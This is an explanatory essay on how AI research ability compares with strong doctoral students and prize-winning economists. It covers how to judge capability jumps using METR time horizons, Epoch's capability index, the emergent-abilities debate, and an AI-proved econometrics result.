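# Can AI research assistance exceed a strong doctoral student? Capability jumps and how to judge them

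## What would it mean for an AI model to exceed a strong doctoral student?

Comparing AI models with doctoral students is an informal way of describing how much research the models can do. The comparison usually concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. In October 2026, these included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers usually run such a model inside a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that works through many steps by itself in a harness is called an agent. Ethan Mollick, in *Sign of the Future*, distinguishes models from harnesses and from the apps people use to reach them, and notes that all of these are improving at once. So a claim that a model beats a student is incomplete unless it includes which harness the model had and how long it ran.

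### How the comparison arose

The best-known early comparison of an AI model to a graduate student came from Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA. In September 2024 he gave a hard problem in complex analysis to o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. With a lot of hints, the model reached a correct and well-written solution, but it did not produce the key ideas and made some serious mistakes. Tao likened this to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student (quoted in Simon Willison, 2024). He originally wrote "static simulation of a" graduate student, but people mostly dropped that qualifier when they repeated the remark. Tao also thought that one or two more rounds of improvement might be enough to reach a competent student's level.

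A few weeks later Tao told *The Atlantic*, in an interview reprinted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), that people had misread the comparison. He said it covered the tedious steps a research assistant works through and left out most of what graduate study involves.

The AI companies were less careful. Before GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-3 felt like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. He said GPT-5 was like talking to "a PhD level expert in any topic", in remarks quoted in Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported a narrower result, that the model matched or beat experts in roughly half of cases on tasks from more than 40 occupations, such as law, logistics and sales. Talking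 like an expert and completing assigned work tasks are both quite different from doing a PhD.

By 2026, scientists were making stronger comparisons based on their own use of AI. In March, Terence Tao judged that AI now "saves more time than it wastes" in mathematics and theoretical physics, though he still considered the models useful assistants, not peers (OpenAI, *Terence Tao*, 2026). In July, Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, went further, telling Grove that AI had risen from junior research assistant to doctoral student, then to postdoc, and now to something like a colleague (Grove, *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, 2026).

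In economics, the comparison that drew the most anger came from Jason Furman of Harvard, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. Furman told Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, that if he had to choose between current AI systems and 20 staff who had PhDs or were working toward them, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" take the AI. He called the AI's output less creative than the best human work, so his claim was more modest than comparisons that liken a model to a future prize-winner. After the criticism, Furman (2026) restated his claim more exactly in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He wrote that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 or so people did when he ran it, but that working out what such a council should do next was a different and more important question.

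### The parts of research

Furman's distinction is easier to apply when research is divided into steps. An economist who studies inflation, for example, first chooses a question, such as whether the way firms decide when to change their prices matters for inflation. The economist then formulates the question by specifying firms, costs and rules for changing prices, and by defining "matters" in numbers. Next, the economist solves the problem by proof, computation or data. Someone must then check the answer for a faulty step or a forgotten case. Finally, the economist judges what the answer means and whether anybody should work differently because of it.

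These stages rarely happen once each and in order. Pietro Ortoleva, a theorist at Princeton, explains in Markus' Academy's *AI for Economic Theorists & Mathematicians Mini-Series* (2026) that theory papers in economics mostly try to illustrate a mechanism, whereas mathematicians try to settle conjectures. The theorist adjusts the assumptions, sees what follows from them, and adjusts again until the assumptions are defensible and the result conveys the insight. A model that only proves what it is given speeds up each round, but the theorist still decides when to stop.

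In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, a November 2026 lecture at Emory University, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham divides knowledge work more coarsely, into production (can we produce the output?), verification (is it correct?) and judgement (was it what we wanted?). Formulating and solving fall mostly under production, checking is verification, and choosing a question and deciding what the answer means both call on judgement. He observes that AI has rapidly made production easier, for code and data analysis as well as for proofs. A doctoral student has to learn all three, and it remains open how much of verification and judgement a model can take over.

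### Five senses of "exceed"

Here, the doctoral-student standard means what a strong student late in a PhD can do on a research task with a stated amount of time and help. Both conditions matter because a student may fail in one afternoon at a problem they would solve in a month with an adviser nearby. It also matters whether the student may use AI, as most now can.

A model might exceed a strong doctoral student by being faster, cheaper, more reliable or broader, or by solving problems the student cannot.

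Speed is the easiest of these to establish. According to OpenAI, Tao's literature searches now take minutes instead of hours or weeks, and he can quickly check whether an odd idea fails immediately. This changes which ideas are worth trying, but it does not require the model to do anything a student couldn't.

Tabarrok (2026) gives evidence on cost and reliability in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, which describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics. A world expert without AI would typically need up to a day to solve one, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost below $3 each. Its initial score was in the high eighties percent, but it rose when the experts rechecked the disputed problems and found subtle errors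 in several of their own solutions. Because the recheck started from disagreements, it could have missed errors that the experts and the model shared. Few doctoral students would do as well across 50 such problems.

In a project called APE, AI agents write whole economics papers. Two of the economists involved, David Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner, ran an AI verifier over 1,000 of them. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842, according to a passage from *The Economist* quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). A separate check of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals found a grave error in about one in ten. The two checks used different methods and neither covered students' drafts, so the results can't be used to rank models against students. They do show that the cost of checking may make a cheaply produced paper expensive.

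Part of the gap between the physics score and the APE papers comes from errors accumulating over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, its chance of finishing a 50-step study without a mistake is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. The harness can raise that chance by catching errors along the way. Furman told Irwin that output is "completely reliable" when separate agents check the facts. That is plausible for a briefing on published data, where each number can be checked against a source, but much less plausible for a paper whose main result depends on a choice of method.

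An AI model can cover far more research than any single person. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes running a model on 4,452 replication packages, the data and code that economists publish with their articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. For 496 articles, it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy, and for 923 it developed an extension missing from the original. A strong student could do this for a handful of articles, though perhaps more carefully.

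People easily mistake broad knowledge for the ability to solve problems nobody else has solved. Ortoleva's Princeton colleague Fedor Sandomirskiy recounts an example from October 2025 in the Markus' Academy series. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature to ten supposedly open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and people claimed it had solved them itself. Finding those solutions was useful, and a student might well have missed them, but the model hadn't produced a new proof.

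Agents running OpenAI's Sol Ultra took 15 hours to settle a conjecture that Sandomirskiy and his co-authors had spent a year on. Two other leading models had already failed to settle it. In mathematics, Goldsmith-Pinkham cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as the latest in a run of such results, and it is far beyond what anyone asks of a doctoral student. So models can already exceed a strong student on hard, well-posed problems.

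This does not carry over to the other parts of research. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions, which is a matter of research taste. Sandomirskiy's agents worked on a conjecture that people had already judged worth a year of their time. In most of the results above, the question likewise came from a person or a published article.

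### What a student gains over the years

Tests of models and students usually compare them on one task at one moment, which suits the model better. Tao complained that o1 would apologise for a mistake, change course for a while and then sometimes return to the approach that had failed. A new session went "back to square one". He said in the UCLA Faculty Association reprint that he was more patient with students because even one who fails completely at a task can learn from it.

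Over five years, a doctoral student learns a great deal that never appears in a problem statement, such as which data sets have well-known flaws. The economist Anton Korinek described his own remaining advantage over AI in similar terms. In remarks published by UVA Darden, he said that an AI could handle anything he could fit into its context window, the text it can take in at one time, as well as he could. He could still connect things beyond that window and draw on his knowledge of data sources and of the world outside the documents, but he added that this advantage "is shrinking fast".

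Tao's objection is two years old, and harnesses have partly met it. Sandomirskiy lets an agent that has been stuck for an hour describe the obstacle in a file and pass it to a stronger model, so a record remains after the session ends. Models also improve from one version to the next, and if Levitt's account is right, they improve faster than any student. But students learn differently, because an adviser's comments on a third-year paper change how the student writes the fourth-year one, while the next version of a model may be much better at everything and still retain nothing from a project an earlier version helped with.

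### The prize-level standard

The prize-level standard is a body of work that changes how a field thinks. In economics, the John Bates Clark Medal is a convenient marker because its winners are still fairly young. The American Economic Association's *John Bates Clark Medal* describes an annual award to an American economist under forty for "the most significant contribution to economic thought and knowledge"; working in the United States is enough to qualify. Paul Samuelson, Kenneth Arrow and Esther Duflo all won it before their Nobel prizes. A typical medallist finished a doctorate perhaps ten years earlier, so even the very best students need years to get from the doctoral standard to the prize-level one.

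The 2026 medal went to Ludwig Straub, a macroeconomist, and one of his results answers the question about firms and prices posed earlier. Economists summarise the link between inflation and the state of the economy in a Phillips curve. A standard modern form is

$$\pi_t = \beta E_t[\pi_{t+1}] + \kappa m_t$$

Here $\pi_t$ is inflation now, $E_t[\pi_{t+1}]$ is the inflation people expect next period, and $m_t$ is how far firms' real costs are above normal. $\beta$ is slightly below one and discounts the future, while $\kappa$ measures how strongly costs affect prices. The usual derivation assumes that firms can reset their prices only at random moments. Real firms are more likely to change a price when it has drifted too far from the one they want. State-dependent pricing models include this behavior, which makes them more realistic but harder to solve, and one might expect them to give a quite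 different account of inflation.

The American Economic Association's *Ludwig Straub, Clark Medalist 2026* (2026) reports that Straub and three co-authors showed that a wide class of price-setting models leads back to familiar Phillips-curve relationships, at least to first order, when shocks are small enough that squared and higher terms hardly matter. A good student might solve one new pricing model and notice that the curve looks familiar. The prized step was to show that this happens across a whole class of models, so other economists know when they can stop arguing about the details of price-setting and where those details still matter.

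Even so, this was one of several papers. The American Economic Association singled out Straub's wider work on heterogeneity, meaning differences between households or firms that older models averaged away. That work includes a method for computing how an economy with many different households responds to a shock, and the method has become central to frontier research and graduate training. Straub did all of this with co-authors, so comparing one model with one prize-winner already simplifies how such work gets done.

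Dolton and Tol (2026), in *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026*, compared the laureates with a pool of up to 374 plausible candidates. Candidates were more likely to win if their best-known paper had more citations and if they had more well-cited papers. With both held fixed, candidates with more total citations were less likely to win. This pattern appears only in the later decades. It is also fragile, because the citation effects disappear when the comparison covers only candidates from the field that won that year. Dolton and Tol do not claim that any of their estimates are causal. AI has made it easy to produce papers in volume; "Any idiot could write 300 papers a year now," Furman told Irwin. Still, the finding gives no support to the idea that volume wins prizes.

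A prize also depends on someone seeing why a result matters. Stefan Hell, who shared the 2014 chemistry Nobel, told Grove that people have come very close to prize-winning discoveries without recognising their importance. Recognition is slow, and Dolton and Tol put the most likely age for winning an economics Nobel at 71 or 72. If a model proves a theorem this year, economists can check the proof this year, but they will have to see what they do with the theorem to know whether it changed how they think.

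## What counts as a sudden jump in research ability?

A capability jump is a gain between successive models that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted. Identifying one requires choosing a measure, fitting a trend to earlier models' results on it, and estimating how far models usually scatter around that trend. A model has jumped on that measure if its result is above the trend by much more than the usual scatter. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether a large gain is a jump. The improvement in study design that Hall and Myers reported needs the same comparison before anyone can call it sudden.

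People also use "jump" for different events. The model may have become much better, its score on one test may have risen sharply, or one researcher may find it far more useful than the previous model. Sometimes the only change is that the public can now use a model that already existed.

A model's gain over its predecessor can vary widely between tests, as it did for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. On APEX-SWE, Mercor's programming test, Fable 5 solved 65.5% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 45.3% for Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) describes this as the largest gain between consecutive frontier releases in the test's history. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, Fable 5 scored only 5.7% higher than its predecessor at more than double the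 price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

Usefulness needs a different test. In a pilot experiment, METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, randomly gave people either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them all to make the same model-training script run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a substantial gain on one task, but the pilot was METR's first use of the method, so there are no earlier results to show whether 1.8 is more than we should expect from models released four months apart.

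### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose an economist asks a model for a derivation with 40 steps, and a mistake in any step ruins the result. As in the 50-step study described earlier, independent errors compound, so a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes the whole derivation with probability

$$P = p^{40}$$

With step reliability of 95%, the model succeeds about 13% of the time. At 98% it succeeds about 45% of the time, and at 99% about 67%. Someone who grades single steps would see only a slight improvement from 95% to 99%, but the economist would go from checking about eight derivations, on average, to find a correct one to checking one or two. If each check takes an afternoon, that improvement would make the model useful every week rather than just interesting to try.

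The same formula gives the longest derivation that a model has an even chance of completing. It is about 14 steps at 95% reliability per step, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of work a model can finish, so if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, that length grows exponentially.

Independence between steps is a strong assumption. Suppose a model never errs on half of all derivations and gets each step right 96% of the time on the other half, for an average of 98% per step. It then completes about 60% of derivations, compared with 45% if every step had an independent 98% chance of being right. Real failures do seem to cluster in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always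 failed on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third. If all failures came from independent errors, far more of the tasks would show mixed results.

The calculation changes even more if the model can find and repair its own mistakes. If it repairs a share $r$ of them, without adding new ones, step reliability in effect rises from $p$ to $p + r(1-p)$. The chance of completing all 40 steps then looks like this:

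| Step reliability before repair | No repair | Repairs half of its mistakes | Repairs four in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 36% | 67% |
| 98% | 45% | 67% | 85% |
| 99% | 67% | 82% | 92% |

So a model that errs on one step in twenty but repairs four in five of its mistakes does as well as one that errs on one step in a hundred and repairs none. Better error repair seems to account for a large part of models' improvement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced METR's main measure, attributes the growth in what models can finish mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

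*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a real case like the 40-step example. Across 19 models tested on multi-step problems in Korean, scores stayed close to zero until training computation reached about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, then rose abruptly. Yet a regression fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' performance at every intermediate step. It failed only at the last step, which in one group of problems was simple division. Since division is hardly a new ability, the paper suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps. The evidence is thin, with only five models at the top of the range, but the explanation is natural.

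### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden jumps for several years. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities appeared abruptly as language models grew. By their definition, which *Emergence* (2025) quotes, an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Typically, models below a certain scale did no better than guessing, and models above it did far better. Examples included multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks. This was exciting but also worrying, because it implied that nobody could predict a large model's abilities by testing small ones.

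Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric might have created many of these leaps. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they pointed out that accuracy and exact match give no credit for an answer that is almost right. When they measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct text, they found smooth and predictable improvement, and they called emergence a possible "mirage". In the 40-step example, a graph of step reliability would show why the leap in completed derivations was coming.

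Later work did not fully settle the matter. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues looked at pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as training improves it. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss drops below a threshold, and that the threshold remains even with continuous metrics. The same paper quotes Lu and colleagues, who doubted emergence for a different reason. They attributed the supposed new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. On that view, the model already had part of the ability before the prompt brought it out.

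Part of the disagreement is about words. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden on a pass-or-fail metric but gradual on a finer one. The answer depends on the purpose, and the finer metric is better for forecasting. If a model's reliability per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a 40-step derivation rises from about 1.5% to 13%. That still looks like failure on a pass-or-fail metric, even though the model has halved its errors per step and is getting close to being useful.

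But someone who needs a proof needs all of it. A proof with 39 valid steps and one invalid step doesn't establish the theorem, and anyone who builds on it inherits the mistake. A partly correct proof still has some value because an expert might be able to repair it, but the expert has to find the bad step first. Pass-or-fail is therefore the right metric for this user, and the sudden change in usefulness is real even if nothing changed suddenly inside the model.

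### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI performance on long tasks on a single scale. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It reflects the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, not how long the agent works. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

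METR found that the time horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The original paper noted that growth may have sped up in 2024. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, gave a doubling time of four months.

The estimated growth rate is much more certain than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 16 hours might be anywhere from 7 to 37. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had stronger people on its harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time as well as the horizons.

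These uncertainties make it hard to identify a jump in one model. In March 2026, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The old trend, with a doubling time of seven months, predicted about 6.4 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the apparent jump was still consistent with that trend. Opus 4.6 could solve most of METR's tasks, which left few hard ones for measuring its horizon precisely. Human times for the longest tasks were also mostly guesses, and by January METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

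In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that judgement lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

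Critics doubt that the horizons carry over to real research at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from test scores with those OpenAI and Google see when their own staff use the models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam is criticizing the extrapolation, and METR largely agrees that there is a gap between tests and real work. It describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real jobs and compares its human times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project. A long horizon is therefore decent evidence of progress on well-specified software tasks, but weak evidence of how much of a research project a model could take over.

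### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, and by 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024.

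Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later models left out of the fit. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models had a one-off gain and a trend two to three times as steep. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the data can't clearly separate a sudden break from a gradual speed-up. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change in the ECI to April 2024, before any reasoning model came out, and the change in METR's horizon to October 2024.

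The full version of o1, released in December 2024, was a capability jump on Epoch's measure. It scored 142.7, while Epoch's trend line for models without reasoning gives a best score of about 134 for the middle of that month. The next frontier model should land within the line's 90% prediction interval nine times out of ten, and that interval reached up to about 139. Epoch fitted the line later, however, so the jump is only established in hindsight. The smaller o1-mini had scored 136.6 in September, which was high but inside the interval, so anyone who announced a break in the trend then would have been right but lacked enough evidence.

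Fable 5 does not pass the same test. It scored 162.5 when the reasoning trend stood at 162.0, with an interval from about 159 to 167. Epoch included Fable 5 when fitting the trend line, which pulls the line slightly towards the model's score, but the half-point gap is tiny even allowing for that. If one extends the trend to mid-November 2026, a new model would have to score above about 174 to count as a jump.

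One company's progress can speed up without the frontier speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On Epoch's index, Claude Opus 4.5 was about four points below the frontier trend in November 2025, and Fable 5 was half a point above it seven months later, so some of Anthropic's faster progress on the index was catching up to the frontier.

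The ECI also leaves out a lot of what makes a colleague useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### What users noticed about Fable 5

Many users were sure that a large jump had happened in June. After a few weeks with Fable 5, Osmani called it "a step change" in *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*. The model had found a bug in video-call software that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had missed, and it had worked out the obscure special cases of a linear-algebra routine without being told what to handle. According to *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also called it a step change, as large as the one with Claude 4.5 the previous November. Karpathy singled out its performance in long sessions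 on very difficult problems.

*The Fabled Fable 5*, by contrast, describes the model as "a bit above-trend on the graphs" and not exactly unexpected. METR came to a similar view of Mythos 5, a closely related model that Anthropic did not release to the public. METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR still judged the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", but it was cautious because the tasks were too few and too easy to show how capable the model might be. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

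Both sides could be describing the same model correctly, partly because they had different starting points. Someone who switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 gained almost five points on the ECI within two weeks of Opus 4.8's release, about as much as the frontier gains in four months. Someone who switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which had scored 161.7 in April, gained less than one point. Osmani's bug was also the kind of pass-or-fail task on which small gains in reliability have large effects. Broad indices average such tasks with others on which models have little room left to improve.

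Still, I would not treat the users' reports as strong evidence of a jump at the frontier.

People write more often about the bug a new model finally found than about the ten it still missed. Karpathy's comparison also suggests that users' impressions differ from the index, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 on the ECI in November 2025, three points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out six days earlier. Either long, difficult sessions depend on abilities that the ECI barely measures, or users' impressions are a poor guide to which models are most capable, and the published scores can't show which explanation is right.

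### Gains from outside the model

A better harness can make the same model look more capable. The model with 95% step reliability completes 13% of 40-step derivations. If a harness lets it try ten times and a checker reliably picks out a correct attempt, its chance of success rises to about 75%, which is higher than the model with 99% step reliability achieves in a single attempt. This assumes that the attempts are independent. GPT-5 always fails certain tasks, which suggests that the real gain would be smaller. The gain also depends on having a reliable checker. Mathematicians have one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but nobody has an equivalent for deciding whether an economic assumption is reasonable.

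METR chooses a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, so its horizons describe a model and harness together. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a model can do at its best, but a longer horizon may be partly due to better software around the model.

More computation per answer has a similar effect. On the same day in April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that spends more computation on each answer. Pro scored three points higher on the ECI, as much as the frontier usually gains in two to three months. Anyone comparing last year's standard version with this year's Pro version would count that difference as progress in the model.

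One of Epoch's four measures, WeirdML, limits this kind of help by giving models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch found no acceleration on it, as a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions, but warns that it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a break with confidence.

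Delayed release can make a step look larger than it was. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that on RiemannBench, a test of research-level mathematics, Opus 4.8 scored 34%, Claude Mythos Preview 43% and Mythos 5 55%. Anthropic already had Mythos Preview when it released Opus 4.8, but had not offered it to the general public. Mythos 5 therefore scored 21 points higher than Anthropic's latest public model until then, Opus 4.8, but only 12 points higher than Mythos Preview.

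Restrictions on access can also hide part of a gain. The public version of Fable 5 passed some requests, mostly science questions, to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score, so the score fairly reflected what a paying customer would get but mixed the abilities of two models.

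## Can a model go beyond the question it was asked?

Almost every score in the previous section comes from a test with questions written in advance, where a model gets no extra credit for noticing that a question is too narrow. Noticing this matters a great deal in research. Straub's prized result about price-setting extended a familiar curve from single economic models to a whole class of them, and an AI model that could regularly do the same would be worth more than one that only proves the statements people give it.

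People use "going further" for several different achievements. Suppose a student asks a model to show that the average of two thermometer readings is more accurate than a single reading, when the two errors are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. A model that proves the average has error variance $\sigma^2/2$ has solved the stated case. If the student then asks about ten thermometers and the model proves that the variance falls to $\sigma^2/10$, it has extended the result on request. If the model adds the ten-thermometer result by itself, that is unprompted generalisation, which means extending a result to a wider class of cases without being asked.

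Finding the right level of generality is harder than any of these. If the two errors have correlation $c$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+c)}{2}$$

This gives the original answer when $c$ is zero and shows that a second thermometer is useless when $c$ is one, because both then have the same error. The formula therefore shows that averaging works by removing the part of the error the thermometers don't share. Someone could extend the result to thermometers whose errors drift, interact and depend on the weather, but the theorem would probably need so many conditions that nobody would use it.

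It matters whether anyone asked, because the request contains information. A student who asks "what if the errors are correlated?" has already picked the assumption worth relaxing, which is often most of the work. Doctoral advisers spend many meetings asking such questions. Osmani's Fable 5 handled special cases that nobody had listed for a linear-algebra routine, but the routine's definition already determined what those cases were.

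### What makes a generalisation worthwhile

A more general theorem has more ways to be false. For example, if a model keeps the answer $\sigma^2/2$ but drops the assumption about correlation, its theorem is false. The whole proof needs checking, not just the new part, because an old step may have relied on the assumption the model removed.

An answer that goes beyond the question also has to do more than relabel the original result. A result about thermometers that holds in Celsius also holds in Fahrenheit, but nobody learns anything from a second proof. The equivalent in economics would be to take an economic model of firms and workers, rename them landlords and tenants, and leave every equation unchanged. Housing economists might find that useful, but only because they had not seen the first paper.

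The value of a generalisation also depends on who needs the new cases, since a theorem that covers many more cases in principle may cover hardly any that come up. In economics, a good sign is that the generalisation removes an assumption that applied researchers know to be false in their own data.

Finally, a worthwhile generalisation usually needs a new idea or reveals a common cause. Extending the proof from two thermometers to ten only adds terms. The correlation formula also needs little new mathematics, but it explains something. This quality is the hardest to judge, partly because good generalisations tend to look obvious in hindsight.

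### A problem two econometricians could not finish

A case from October 2026 illustrates these distinctions. In *AI in Econometric Theory*, Andrews and Mikusheva (2026) describe how an AI model solved a problem they had worked on intermittently since 2019. Both are established econometricians, and Isaiah Andrews won the Clark Medal in 2021.

The problem concerns instrumental variables, a method for estimating causes without an experiment. Suppose an economist wants to know how much an extra year of school raises wages. People who stay in school longer may also have richer parents, so a direct comparison of wages mixes the effect of schooling with the effect of family wealth. An instrument is something that affects wages only by changing schooling. A law that raises the school-leaving age might qualify. If the law adds half a year of schooling on average and raises wages by 4%, a full year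 raises them by about 8%. Economists call the law's effect on schooling the first stage and its effect on wages the reduced form. The estimate is the reduced form divided by the first stage.

Economists call an instrument weak when its first stage is small relative to the sampling error. If the law really adds only a twentieth of a year of schooling, and the sampling error is about as large, the estimated first stage might come out at 0.1, 0.01 or −0.03. Dividing by such a number could make the estimated effect of schooling enormous or give it the wrong sign.

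With several instruments, the standard method is two-stage least squares (TSLS). It can be pictured as plotting each instrument's reduced form against its first stage and fitting a line through the origin, with some instruments weighted more than others. The slope of the line is the estimate.

Andrews and Mikusheva compare TSLS with alternatives using mean squared error, the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth over many hypothetical samples. One estimator dominates another if its mean squared error is no higher for any possible truth and lower for at least one. Statisticians call a dominated estimator inadmissible. Dominance is a demanding standard, because an alternative that does better for almost every possible truth but slightly worse for one does not meet it.

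TSLS belongs to a family of estimators called the generalised method of moments, or GMM, which pick the value that best satisfies a set of equations. Andrews and Mikusheva started from the observation that these estimates can jump when the data change only slightly. Decision theory implies that, under certain conditions, an estimator that no other dominates must respond smoothly to the data. GMM estimators don't, so some other estimator must dominate them. An early version of the resulting paper, *GMM is Inadmissible Under Weak Identification* (2022), used simulations to compare TSLS with "bagged" versions of it, which average the estimate over many altered copies of the data.

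The theorem had two limits. It required bounds on the size of the effect and the strength of the instruments, and it proved that a better estimator existed without giving a formula for one. Journals rejected the paper several times, partly for these reasons. One journal invited a revision in 2024, and the pair admit they have been "negligent" in returning it. Before and after the rejections, they tried to get a stronger result for TSLS alone, measured by squared error, and failed repeatedly.

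Both economists had found models useful for checking proofs since 2025, but despite sustained experimentation, neither had found them particularly helpful for writing proofs before early 2026. By October a commercially available model could prove what they had been unable to. This is only two people's experience, but unlike most users' reports, it concerns a fixed problem they knew extremely well. They call the result "entirely unsurprising", given what models had recently done in mathematics.

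### What GPT-6 Astra proved

The model, GPT-6 Astra, proved that TSLS is dominated when there are at least three instruments, with no bound on their strength or on the size of the effect. It also supplied explicit formulas for several better estimators. (With one or two instruments, the mean squared error of TSLS is infinite, so beating it is easy.)

Astra also proved the result for heterogeneous treatment effects, which differ from person to person. For example, a law might keep some 15-year-olds in school and raise their wages by 10%, while a scholarship keeps some 18-year-olds in education and raises theirs by 5%. Schooling then has no single effect to estimate, so the target becomes a weighted average of the effects on the people whose schooling each instrument changed. Under suitable assumptions, TSLS estimates this average.

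Allowing heterogeneous effects changes the problem itself. With three instruments and one common effect, four numbers describe the truth, namely the three first stages and the effect. With heterogeneous effects, the three reduced forms can take any values, so describing the truth takes six numbers, the three first stages and the three reduced forms. An estimator that dominates TSLS has to do at least as well as TSLS over this larger set of possibilities.

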